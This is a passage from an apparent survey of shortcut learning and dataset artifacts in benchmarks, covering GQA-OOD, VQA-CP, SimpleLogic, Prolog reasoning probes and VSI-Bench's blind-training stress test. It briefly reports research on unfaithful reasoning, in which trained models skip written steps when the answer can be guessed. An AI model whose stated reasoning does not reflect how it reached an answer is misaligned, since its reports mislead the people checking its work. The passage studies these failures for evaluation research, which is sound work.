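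MMN and LXMERT both score 59.6% on ordinary GQA, but Kervadec and colleagues conclude from the tail scores that MMN struggles more with rare answers. The evidence for this is weak, because MMN trails LXMERT by only 1.8 points on the tail, which is close to the standard error, and by 2.2 points on the head.

The blind LSTM's 24.0% shows that a model can get some tail questions right by guessing. GQA-OOD measures rarity only within a local group, and the rest of a question's wording can still point to an answer that is rare in that group. Another of the team's measures labels a model as reasoning whenever it correctly gives a rare answer, so it would credit a blind model with reasoning each time the model guessed such an answer correctly.

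Subtracting the LSTM's score gives a fairer measure of what the image contributes. LXMERT leads the LSTM by 22.9 points on the head and 25.8 on the tail, so the image helps slightly more with tail questions.

### VQA-CP and the reversed answers

In VQA-CP, the earlier benchmark that Hudson and Manning criticised, answers common in the training set are usually rare in the test set. Its designers sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, then randomly assigned each combination of question type and answer to one of the two sets.

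*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows how much a method can gain from this reversal alone. It describes a program that looks only at a question's type and picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to the answer's training frequency. The program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions. The best published methods in the same comparison scored 72.8% and 31.1%. The program scored almost zero on all other questions, because they had too many possible answers.

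VQA-CP also has no validation set, so most developers used test scores to choose their models' settings. A method could then benefit from the reversal even if its developers had not planned to exploit it.

The usual check on ordinary performance tended to hide the problem. Developers retrained their models on VQA v2, which is the source of VQA-CP's second version and has a more even split of answers to each question. On questions held out from VQA-CP's own training data, inverting the frequencies lowered the random guesser's accuracy on yes/no questions by 15 points, from 70.1% to 55.4%. After retraining on VQA v2, accuracy fell by only about 1 point, because there was little skew left to invert.

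GQA-OOD avoids these faults. Developers train on GQA's normal training set, tune on a validation set with its own head and tail, and get both scores from a single model. They could still artificially raise tail accuracy by making a model avoid common answers. In the example with 60, 20, 10 and 10 questions, always giving the second most common answer scores 50% on the tail. It also scores 0% on the head, so readers can spot the trick if developers report both scores.

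### Methods that help on one benchmark and not the other

Kervadec and colleagues used GQA-OOD to retest three methods for reducing bias. RUBi trains the main model together with a branch that receives only the question. The branch accounts for answers that are predictable from the wording, so training puts less pressure on the main model to learn them. Developers remove the branch before testing. BP works similarly but uses a table of answer frequencies for each group instead of a branch. LM is a version of BP in which the model learns how much weight to give the table.

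| Model | Tail | Head | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 42.1 | 49.1 | 40.1 |
| BUTD with RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| BUTD with LM | 32.2 | 35.9 | 52.0 |
| BUTD with BP | 30.8 | 34.5 | 39.9 |

LM had the highest score on VQA-CP but lost about 10 points on the tail. Its 52.0% on VQA-CP appears to come from a version with an extra penalty, which the team left out on GQA because it lowered accuracy. Without the penalty, the published score is 48.8%. All three methods narrowed the gap between head and tail accuracy, but only because head accuracy fell further. Ranking the models by the size of this gap would have put LM ahead of LXMERT.

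When the team kept RUBi's question-only branch during testing, tail accuracy returned to 42.1%, so removing what the branch had learned about common answers had also hurt the model on rare ones.

*Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on GQA-OOD's validation set and found smaller losses. RUBi lowered BUTD's tail accuracy only from 42.6% to 42.2%, so the large drop reported in 2020 may have come from how that team trained it. Another method, CF, subtracts the effect of the question alone from the model's prediction. It raised BUTD's VQA-CP score from 38.0% to 54.0% but lowered its tail accuracy to 41.1%. A variant of CF raised tail accuracy by 1.6 points but did not improve the VQA-CP score. On a different base model, the same variant lowered tail accuracy by more than 6 points.

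Ma and colleagues consider GQA-OOD's test set too small. They give its size as 12,578 questions, but that is the size of GQA's own test set. GQA-OOD's has only 2,796, which strengthens their objection. They also want benchmarks to cover shortcuts that depend on the image, since GQA-OOD and VQA-CP both define rarity based on the question.

Later benchmarks test more kinds of change between training and test data. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) sorts these changes by type and measures their size. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7% on ordinary items and 58.9% on the harder out-of-distribution set. Because the two sets contain different items, the drop could have several causes, and so could a drop between GQA-OOD's head and tail.

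### Rare, hard to see or mislabelled

One of GQA-OOD's tail questions is "Which kind of clothing is white?", and the correct answer is "glove". The blind LSTM answered "shirt", while LXMERT, BUTD, BAN4 and MMN all answered "coat". They may have guessed a common kind of white clothing, but a glove is also smaller than a coat and easier for an object detector to miss.

These explanations can produce the same scores. Suppose a model identifies the right answer in half of the images, whatever the answer is, and gives the most common answer for the rest. It scores 100% on the head and 50% on the tail. A second model that never guesses from frequency but recognises common things twice as reliably as rare ones could get the same scores.

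Wrong labels could also lower tail accuracy. For *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) checked 600 questions from GQA's test set by hand and found that 6.7% had a wrong answer. They didn't report head and tail separately, but even if every question were equally likely to be mislabeled, the wrong labels would be concentrated in the tail.

Suppose the 60, 20, 10 and 10 questions in the earlier example are counted by their true answers. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label is one of the other three answers at random, about 4 questions move from the head to the tail and only 1 moves the other way. Roughly 13% of the tail labels are then wrong, compared with under 2% of the head labels. A model that identified the true answer 55% of the time, whether common or rare, would score about 54% on the head and a little under 50% on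 the tail, a gap similar to those in the table of seven models. Real labelling errors may not be random, though. If annotators tend to write down the usual answer by mistake, fewer errors end up in the tail.

Synonyms cause a related problem. Luo and colleagues found that in 9.1% of questions, a synonym or a more general word would also have been correct, as with "batsman" for "batter". If the label is the less common word, a model that answers with the more common one is marked wrong on a tail question even though its answer fits the picture. When the team accepted alternative answers, LXMERT's score on GQA rose from 60.1% to 64.6%.

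Label errors can't explain the whole gap between head and tail accuracy. When two models, one trained on balanced data and one on unbalanced data, were tested on the same labels, the one trained on unbalanced data did worse on the tail. Part of the gap therefore depends on what a model has learned about answer frequencies, but the published scores don't show how large that part is. Rechecking the labels on a sample of head and tail questions would provide an estimate of the error rate for each group.

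### What a model with perfect sight does

Kervadec and colleagues also trained a "visual oracle", a model that receives a list of the objects in the picture from GQA's annotations instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy was nearly the same for common and rare answers, even at the strictest cut-offs. *VisQA* (2021), which describes a tool for inspecting such models, reports accuracy of about 80% for an oracle on questions with rare answers, compared with about 20% for a standard model.

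The oracle learned from training data with the same skewed answers, so the skew alone doesn't force a model to guess. In a follow-up, *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) argued that poor vision is the main reason models exploit bias. When a detector misses or misidentifies an object, the model can't work out the answer, so its best guess is the common one. They took the oracle's results as evidence that it was closer to real reasoning, but acknowledged they had no formal proof.

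However, annotation errors don't lower the oracle's score, because GQA's generator computed the correct answers from the same annotations that the oracle reads. If an annotator labeled a blue rose red, the oracle is marked correct for answering "red", while a model that answers "blue" from the photograph is marked wrong. The oracle's similar scores on rare and common answers therefore show that rare answers are no harder once a model has the annotations, but they don't distinguish rare answers that are hard to see from rare answers that are wrong.

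The follow-up also tested whether a model could keep what the oracle had learned. The team trained an oracle, copied most of its parameters into a new model and continued training with ordinary detector output. Tail accuracy rose from 42.9% to 48.5%, and the team described the gain as particularly large for rare answers. But head accuracy rose slightly more, from 49.5% to 55.5%, so the new model was better overall but no less dependent on common answers. Pretraining on images and text without an oracle raised tail accuracy nearly as much, to 47.5%, and adding the oracle to that pretraining raised it only to 48.3%. *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (2021) reports that such models still lose much of their reasoning ability when they switch from annotations to noisy detector output.

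## Generated logic problems and statistical features

Much of the skew in GQA's answers comes from the real world. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found clues to the answers even in logic problems built from arbitrary words, which have no such background. Some of these clues follow from the rules of logic, so they appear in nearly any sample that a generator is likely to draw.

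### SimpleLogic

Each SimpleLogic problem has facts ("Alice is kind"), if-then rules ("If kind and calm, then happy") and a query ("Is Alice happy?"). The label is "true" if the facts and rules prove the query and "false" if they don't. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions.

A short procedure called forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions it has already proved, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it can prove nothing new. Suppose Alice is kind and calm, and the rules are "If kind and calm, then happy" and "If happy, then brave". The first round proves that she is happy and the second that she is brave, so the query "Is Alice brave?" has a reasoning depth of 2. SimpleLogic includes problems up to depth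 6. For an unprovable query, the depth is roughly how many steps back a solver must look before every attempted proof fails.

All SimpleLogic problems use the same sentence patterns, and the meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answers. A model that has learned forward chaining should therefore solve any of them, regardless of how the problems were generated.

### A hand-built BERT that solves every problem

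Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole text at once and, in this task, outputs only a label. They first set its weights by hand to prove that it can represent the solution.

The first layer splits each rule into up to three conditions and a conclusion, and gives each of these a code for its adjective and a number, which is 1 if the adjective is proved and 0 if not. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. Every later layer performs one round of forward chaining. For each condition, the layer finds a conclusion with the same code among all the rules and copies its number. The copying is slightly inexact, so a proved condition receives at least 0.8 and an unproved one at most 0.2. The layer then adds the three values and marks the rule's conclusion as proved if they total at least 2.4, which is possible only if all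 three conditions are proved, since two proved conditions and an unproved one total at most 2.2.

A model with n layers can perform n − 2 steps of reasoning in this way, so the standard 12-layer BERT can handle problems up to depth 10. In the team's test, the hand-built model solved every problem up to that depth. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Two samplers for the same problems

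Drawing uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic problems would make a poor data set because large problems far outnumber small ones. Over 99.99% of the draws would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The team therefore wrote two samplers that cover a range of sizes.

Rule-Priority sets the number of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills them in at random, selects a query, and then computes the label by forward chaining.

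Label-Priority first sorts the adjectives into layers and randomly labels each one true or false. Each adjective above the bottom layer then gets a rule whose conditions are adjectives from the layer below with the same label. The sampler adds more random rules but skips any that would prove a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts.

Either sampler can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce the same problem with different frequencies. They also leave different clues. For example, the check in Label-Priority removes only rules that conclude in a false adjective. If half the adjectives are true, a random rule with one, two or three conditions has only true conditions 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the time. False adjectives therefore keep about 71% as many of the random rules as true ones do, and a model could beat chance by counting the rules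 that end in the query word. (This figure is a calculation from the published algorithm.)

The team generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 at each reasoning depth, and trained a BERT model on each set. They trained a third model on a mixture of the two sets. The table gives test accuracy in percent at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
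| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
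| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on Rule-Priority problems scored 95.5% on new problems from the same sampler and 57.3% on problems from the other sampler. The same procedure solves both sets, so the model had not learned it.

A model that followed the rules correctly but ran out of steps would do worse as proofs got longer. That could describe the model trained on Rule-Priority, but not the one trained on Label-Priority, whose accuracy on Rule-Priority problems was lowest at depth 2 (53.0%) and rose to 69.2% at depth 6.

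Training on both samplers taught the model to handle both, but not to solve the task in general. When the team changed Label-Priority slightly, so that a provable query had more alternative proofs on average, accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.6% to 55.2%.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem never makes a provable query unprovable, because the old proof still works. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A new rule can also complete a proof that was missing a step, so if a generator draws its rules at random, queries are more often provable in problems with many rules.

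A problem might have ten adjectives, three of which are facts, a query that is one of the other seven, and rules with one condition each. A random rule leads directly from a fact to the query with probability 1/10 × 3/9, or 1/30. With 10 rules, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (29/30)¹⁰, or about 29%. With 40 rules, it is about 74%. Counting proofs with more than one step raises both figures.

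Zhang and colleagues found that queries in their Rule-Priority problems were more often provable when the problem had more rules. The share of provable queries was 49.9% in problems with 38 rules and 92.7% in problems with 80 rules.

The number of facts is a clue for the same reason. Another clue is the branching factor, which is the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one adjective. Rules with more conditions apply less often. If 60% of the adjectives are proved, a rule with one condition applies about 60% of the time and a rule with three conditions about 22% of the time. Problems with a high branching factor are therefore less often provable.

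The team call such clues statistical features and argue that they are inherent in the task. Most artifacts in the earlier cases came from a designer's choices, such as making every wrong option a small change to the right one, but the number of rules can predict the label even when the designer has made no mistake. All three features appeared in Rule-Priority, Label-Priority and uniform samples.

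But the strength of the link depends on the sampler. This would explain the failures in the cross-tests, because a model that has learned how often a query is provable with 60 rules in one data set will apply the wrong rate in another.

### Balancing one feature

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the team built a version of the Rule-Priority data in which that number did not predict whether a problem was provable. For each number of rules, they discarded problems with the more common label until half of the rest were provable.

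Balancing provable and unprovable problems at each rule count removes many of the larger problems. The original data had 2,322 problems with 80 rules, but only about 170 of them were unprovable, so keeping an equal number of provable ones would leave 339. Problems with 38 rules were almost balanced already, so 6,822 of 6,860 would remain. A model trained on the balanced data would rarely see a large problem.

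The team therefore generated about ten times as much data and discarded most of it, so that the data set kept its size and its mix of rule counts. This took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, which made up 90% of the data. Balancing problems with up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times as much data and taken over 200 hours.

At depth 6, the accuracy of the two models was as follows.

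| Trained on | Rule-Priority | Balanced Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The model trained on the original data lost 7.2 points when the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues write that only the model's use of the number of rules can explain the drop. But the model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points on the same comparison, so the balanced problems may be somewhat harder, since balancing keeps more of the unusual cases, such as queries that remain unprovable despite 80 rules. The other 4.6 points are better evidence that the first model relied on the number of rules.

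Balancing raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing the clue made the model learn something more general. However, a model trained on Label-Priority problems scores 99.0% on them, so balancing closed only about a quarter of the gap. The balanced model must still have relied on other features.

### The cost of balancing several features

The cost of balancing follows from how well a feature predicts the label. Suppose a generator produces N problems with a certain feature value, and a share p of them, more than half, have the same label. Only N(1 − p) have the other label. Keeping all of those and an equal number of the common kind leaves 2N(1 − p) problems. To end up with N balanced problems, the generator must therefore produce

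1/(2(1 − p))

times as many. For the problems with 80 rules, p is 0.927 and the formula gives 6.8, which matches the drop from 2,322 to 339. If the designer wants to keep the original mix of feature values, the most lopsided value determines the cost for the whole data set.

Combining features makes the label easier to predict, so balancing the labels requires generating more examples. Zhang and colleagues calculated this for one combination of feature values in the Rule-Priority data.

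| Feature values | Share provable (p) | Formula | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Also a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Also 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The small difference in the first row is probably due to rounding.

The team describe the growth as roughly exponential. Three numbers are weak evidence for that, but there is a reason to expect it. The formula can also be written as (1 + o)/2, where o = p/(1 − p) is the odds that the query is provable. In the table, the odds rise from about 10 to 1 to 39 to 1, and then to 110 to 1. A feature multiplies the odds if it adds independent evidence, but changes them little if it mostly repeats what the others reveal. Once the odds are high, multiplying them multiplies the formula's value by nearly as much.

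The paper concludes that removing all such features is computationally infeasible, but the figures in the table don't show this by themselves. At the speed the team reported, generating 55.6 times the data would take about 110 hours on the same computer, and AGQA 2.0 kept only about one in 250 of its generated existence questions. However, 55.6 is a minimum, because other combinations of values may be more lopsided, and each added feature creates more combinations to balance. The larger obstacle is that designers can balance only the features they have thought of, and a neural network may find others.

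### Reasoning models on similar problems

Unlike current reasoning models, BERT gave its answer without writing out any steps, and it learned the task from problems generated by one or two samplers. Writing out each step allows a model to carry out forward chaining in its output. A model that has never trained on a sampler's problems has had no chance to learn that sampler's frequencies.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 and small trained models on new SimpleLogic-style problems with depths up to 11. GPT-5 scored 100% without any training on the task. Features such as the number of rules almost never determine the label completely, so a perfect score on 3,600 problems is strong evidence that the model worked out the proofs. The small models, trained on 40,000 problems up to depth 7, behaved more like the earlier BERT, with average accuracy falling from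 90% on the shallowest problems to 50% on the deepest.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% on problems with ordinary adjectives but about 65% when random character strings replaced them. Swapping the words does not change how well the number of rules predicts the label, so losing that clue can't explain the drop. The model may have relied on familiar words, or it may have had trouble copying the strings. The experiment used a single sampler, so it did not repeat the cross-test between Rule-Priority and Label-Priority.

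Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, studied a related clue in 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. Because adding a clause never makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, the number of clauses per variable predicts the answer, much as the number of rules does in SimpleLogic. Nearly all random formulas have a solution when this ratio is far below about 4.27, and almost none do when it is far above. Near 4.27, the ratio does not help predict the answer.

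All five models tested did much worse near the tipping point, but ordinary solving programs also need the most time there, so the drop doesn't prove that the models relied on the ratio elsewhere. Horn-SAT, a restricted version that a program can solve quickly at any ratio, is a better comparison with SimpleLogic, because checking whether a SimpleLogic query is provable amounts to solving a Horn-SAT problem. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five that the team classed as a reasoning model, was nearly perfect on Horn-SAT and did no worse near the tipping point, so it apparently didn't need the ratio.

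### Longer proofs and paired queries

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, removed the rule-count clue without discarding any data. They generated small programs in the logic programming language Prolog and posed two queries about each one. Each program contains every fact needed to prove the first query. For the second query, which concerns different objects, the generator alters one of the necessary facts. Because both queries use the same program, the number of facts, number of rules and branching factor are the same for both labels.

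This pairing balances every feature of the program at once, but not features that involve the query. If the altered fact now names some third object, for example, the objects in the unprovable query appear one time fewer among the facts. A model could compare the two sets of objects and get the answer by counting names. (The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.)

The eight reasoning models tested don't appear to have found such a shortcut. They did well on shallow proofs, but beyond depth 10 most approached 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. GPT-5.5, the best of them, scored 67% at depth 20. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports a similar collapse for R1 and OpenAI's o3 on generated proofs that required them to look further ahead, and attributes some of the remaining accuracy to guessing.

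Deeper Prolog proofs also come with longer programs, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested four open models on queries of different depths about the same programs. With the text held at about 2,600 tokens, accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. On much shorter programs, the same models scored 99.1% at depth 0. Longer text and deeper proofs therefore both made the task harder.

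Many of the models' errors were provable queries they called "unprovable", an answer they gave more often as proofs got longer. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It also correctly rejected 91 unprovable ones, but its written reasoning named the missing fact for only 11% of those answers. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries, and the summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact for 34 of them.

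Unlike BERT, these models did not learn the habit from this generator, but it can distort a generated benchmark in the same way. If most of the deep queries in a test were unprovable, a model that answered "unprovable" whenever it lost track would seem to be good at long proofs. The paired queries limit that strategy to 50% accuracy.

### Training reasoning models on generated problems

A model trained to write out its steps can still learn a shortcut if the training data contain one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained to solve (a − b) × c by writing out the subtraction and then the multiplication. The arithmetic is modulo 38, so the answer is always 0 if c is 0, and half the time if c is 19. The models relied more on skipping the first step on problems with such values of c.

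Developers increasingly train reasoning models on generated problems, which could recreate the conditions of the BERT experiments. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a model on 2,000 closely related maths problems. Its accuracy rose by 17.5 points on the most similar test problems. The gain disappeared on less similar problems, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points on the least similar. Each test set had only 80 problems, so that fall amounts to two problems, but the disappearance of the gain is clear.

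Removing certain training examples may prevent some shortcuts. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide which points in a network are connected, a task similar to following a chain of one-condition rules. A two-layer model was nearly perfect on random networks but failed on almost every network made of two separate chains. The team proved that a simplified model with L layers can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ links. If too many training networks contain longer paths, training favours a shortcut based on how many links each point has. When the team removed those networks, the models learned the general method.

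That explanation doesn't fully account for the SimpleLogic results. BERT had enough layers to solve problems of depth 10, and its training problems went only to depth 6, but it still learned statistical features. A solution that a model can represent may still be hard to find in training.

Selecting training problems for one property can also introduce a new clue to the answer. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, studied generators that build a problem around a proof of a chosen length. Such a problem may have an unintended shorter proof, so the team compared training on problems that required nearly all of the planned steps with training on problems that required three at most. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the text or contradicted it. The first set initially seemed better, by 11 points on one test, but most of that advantage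 came from the word "not", because negated statements in that set were much more often contradictions. After the team balanced negation in both sets and repeated the training 14 times, they found no clear difference in accuracy on any test.

The same clue is stronger in ProofWriter, an older set of generated logic problems. In its test data, 96% of the contradicted statements are negated, compared with 7% of those that follow from the text. Answering "contradiction" whenever the statement is negated scores 94.5% without using any of the problems' facts or rules. Like Zhang and colleagues, Juran and colleagues trained their models mainly to predict labels. They leave open whether their conclusions about training data also apply to models that learn to write out their reasoning.

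## VSI-Bench and training on the test set

Zhang and colleagues could balance their logic problems only for clues they had already thought of, such as the number of rules. Brown and colleagues propose a way to look for clues that designers haven't thought of. Before releasing a benchmark, its designers train a model on the test questions without the images or video and measure how well it learns to predict the answers. Their main example is VSI-Bench, the video test on which a model given no video improved almost as much from training as a model given the video.

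### How VSI-Bench makes its questions

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions of eight kinds about 288 videos of real interiors. The videos come from three collections of 3D scans. The collections record which objects each scene contains and their positions and sizes, so a program can fill in question templates and compute the answers. People planned the routes for the route-planning questions, and a program generated the other questions.

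| Task | What the question asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | How many objects of one kind are in the room | Number |
| Object size | The longest dimension of an object, in centimetres | Number |
| Absolute distance | The distance between two objects, in metres | Number |
| Room size | The floor area, in square metres | Number |
| Relative distance | Which of four objects is closest to another | Option |
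| Relative direction | Where C is for someone who stands by A and faces B | Option |
| Appearance order | The order in which four objects first appear | Option |
| Route planning | The missing turns in a route | Option |

Yang and colleagues give partial credit for numerical answers because requiring exact numbers would be too strict. If the true value is y and the model answers ŷ, the relative error is |ŷ − y|/y. This error is compared with ten limits (50%, 45% and so on down to 5%), and the score, called mean relative accuracy, is the share of limits it falls below. If a table is 100 cm long and the model answers 88, the error is 12%, which is below eight of the ten limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

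As precautions, Yang and colleagues limited the number of questions per scene, spread the correct options as evenly as possible over the answer letters, and had people check the questions. They also ran a blind test, without the video, on six of the strongest models of the time. The models generally scored below a baseline that gives the most common answer for each task. GPT-4o averaged 34.0% with the video and 14.5% without it. They concluded that the video was essential.

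However, none of this tested what a model could learn from VSI-Bench's own answers. A model that has never trained on such questions has no information about which answers are common. Even with the video, 7 of the 12 open models scored below the most-common-answer baseline.

### Counts of two and standard dishwashers

Over half of the counting answers are "2", partly because the generator never asks about an object that occurs only once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the kinds of object in a set of rooms occur once, 22% twice, 9% three times and 9% more often. After the generator excludes those that occur once, "2" is the answer to 22 of every 40 questions, or 55%. Including them would be no better, because "1" would then be the answer 60% of the time.

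The scoring rule makes guessing more rewarding because it gives partial credit for close answers. An answer of "2" scores 1 if the true count is 2 and 0.4 if it is 3. A model can benefit from this by accident. Yang and colleagues found that LongVILA-8B, a video model, scored 47.5% on counting without the video because it tends to answer "2".

Object sizes are predictable for a different reason. Manufacturers make some things in standard sizes, as these figures from Brown and colleagues show.

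| Object | Mean size (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 | 3.4 |
| Washer | 87.1 | 5.0 |
| Bed | 216.1 | 17.2 |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| Radiator | 146.3 | 110.4 |

A model that always answers with the mean size for an object's category gets full marks on a dishwasher that is one standard deviation larger or smaller than average, because the error is under 5%. It scores 0.9 on a bed that is one standard deviation from average. On a ceiling light, it scores 0.2 if the light is one standard deviation larger than average and 0 if it is one standard deviation smaller.

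It is debatable whether relying on typical object sizes is a shortcut. Yang and colleagues include common sense about object sizes among the skills that spatial reasoning needs, and a person estimating a dishwasher's height would probably use it too. But if a model can answer a question equally well without the video, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model judged the size from the video. To test that skill, a designer could ask only about kinds of objects whose sizes vary, or choose examples of unusual sizes.

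### Training on 10,000 similar questions

The model that Brown and colleagues trained on 10,000 similar questions was LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model. The table gives its scores on VSI-Bench.

| | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

The second column shows that a model can get most of such a gain without seeing the video. A developer who saw only the first column might conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning. The sighted model may still have used the video, learning to see the answers to some questions that the blind model learned to guess. Only a test on questions without the patterns could distinguish seeing from guessing.

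The blind model scored 8 points below the most-common-answer baseline (34.0%) before training and almost 11 points above it afterwards. Some of the 18.8-point gain therefore came from matching that simple rule. The rest must have come from finer patterns, such as the typical size of each kind of object.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

The Test-set Stress-Test uses the benchmark's own questions, so it works even if a designer doesn't have 10,000 spare questions from the same templates. It randomly divides the questions into five folds, trains a language model on the text and correct answers of four, and tests it on the fifth. This is repeated five times with a different fold held out each time, so every question is answered by a model that did not train on it. With VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, each round trains on 4,104 and tests on 1,026.

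The language model is Qwen2-7B, which never receives an image. Brown and colleagues fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then subtract the model's zero-shot score, which it gets without this training, from its score after training. The difference estimates how much a model can learn from regularities in the test, as opposed to what it already knew.

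| Benchmark | Questions | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Templates, about videos | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Templates, about images | 13.1 |
| MMStar | Not from templates, about images | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | Not from templates, about videos | 4.1 |
| MMMU | College-level exams with images | −0.7 |

CV-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about counts, positions, depth and distance. The two benchmarks built from templates have by far the largest gains, as expected if the generators are the source of the patterns.

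MMMU is a useful control because models often answer its questions correctly without the image. GPT-4o does so on 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions, yet training Qwen2-7B on some of the questions didn't help it at all on the rest. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes from knowledge the models already have. A high blind score can therefore mean that some questions don't need their images, while a large gain from training can mean that the answers follow a pattern. However, each round trains on only about 720 of the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set, and a model might find more patterns with more data.

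shash42 reports a related result for MMMU Pro, a harder version. A simple classifier got at least half of the questions right from the answer options alone. He treats this as a lower bound on how many questions have shortcuts, since a stronger model might find others. But the classifier worked from a language model's numerical representations of the options, which carry some of that model's knowledge. Like the science questions discussed earlier, some of MMMU Pro's may be answerable from the options by someone who knows the subject.

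MMStar's gain is harder to explain, because the benchmark excludes questions that language models could answer without the image. The screening itself may account for part of the gain. Removing the questions that blind models get right can push their zero-shot scores below chance, and training could then raise the scores just by returning them to chance.

The gain can also come partly from learning things unrelated to patterns in the answers, such as replying with a number instead of a sentence. It therefore depends on the choice of model and the details of scoring. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and reported gains of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. They presented this as evidence that shortcuts were widespread in all the benchmarks they tested. The figures in the table are from the October 2026 version,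 which no longer supports that claim for MMMU.

### Questions about the same video

Random folds can leak answers when a benchmark has many questions about each scene. VSI-Bench has about 18 per video, so nearly every held-out question has others about the same video in the training folds. For example, if a bin is to the left of someone who stands by the sofa and faces the television, then the television is to the right of someone who stands there and faces the bin. A model trained on the first question could answer the second by reversing the first answer. The text doesn't name the video, but an unusual combination of objects may identify it.

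Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all the questions about a video in the same fold, so any remaining gain must come from patterns that hold across videos. The earlier experiment with 10,000 questions gives a rough idea of how much those patterns help on VSI-Bench. Its training scenes were different from the test scenes, and the blind model still gained 18.8 points. The two experiments used different models and amounts of data, but this result makes it unlikely that most of the 17.9-point gain depends on repeated videos.

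### The random-forest version

A trained language model doesn't show which patterns it learned, so Brown and colleagues built a second version with a random forest, the kind of classifier that exposed the patterns in CLadder. It runs on an ordinary processor and reports how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

The team chose features separately for each question type. For appearance order, the features include how often an object comes first, second, third or fourth in the correct answers, and how often one object comes before another. For relative distance, they include how often each of the four options is correct. For object size, the forest receives the kind of object and five statistics about it, such as its average size on a logarithmic scale. All these statistics come from the training folds.

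On object size, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. The average size accounted for 96.8% of the total importance, so the forest was mostly predicting the typical size of each kind of object. Brown and colleagues warn that this explains only how the forest answers. A video model may answer the same questions correctly in a different way.

The forest's score doesn't predict how an ordinary model would do, because the forest uses features that people designed after studying the templates, along with statistics about the test's own answers, which a model taking the test normally doesn't have. A high score shows that the answers are predictable from those features, but a low score may only mean that the designers chose the wrong ones. Good features are hard to identify on benchmarks without templates.

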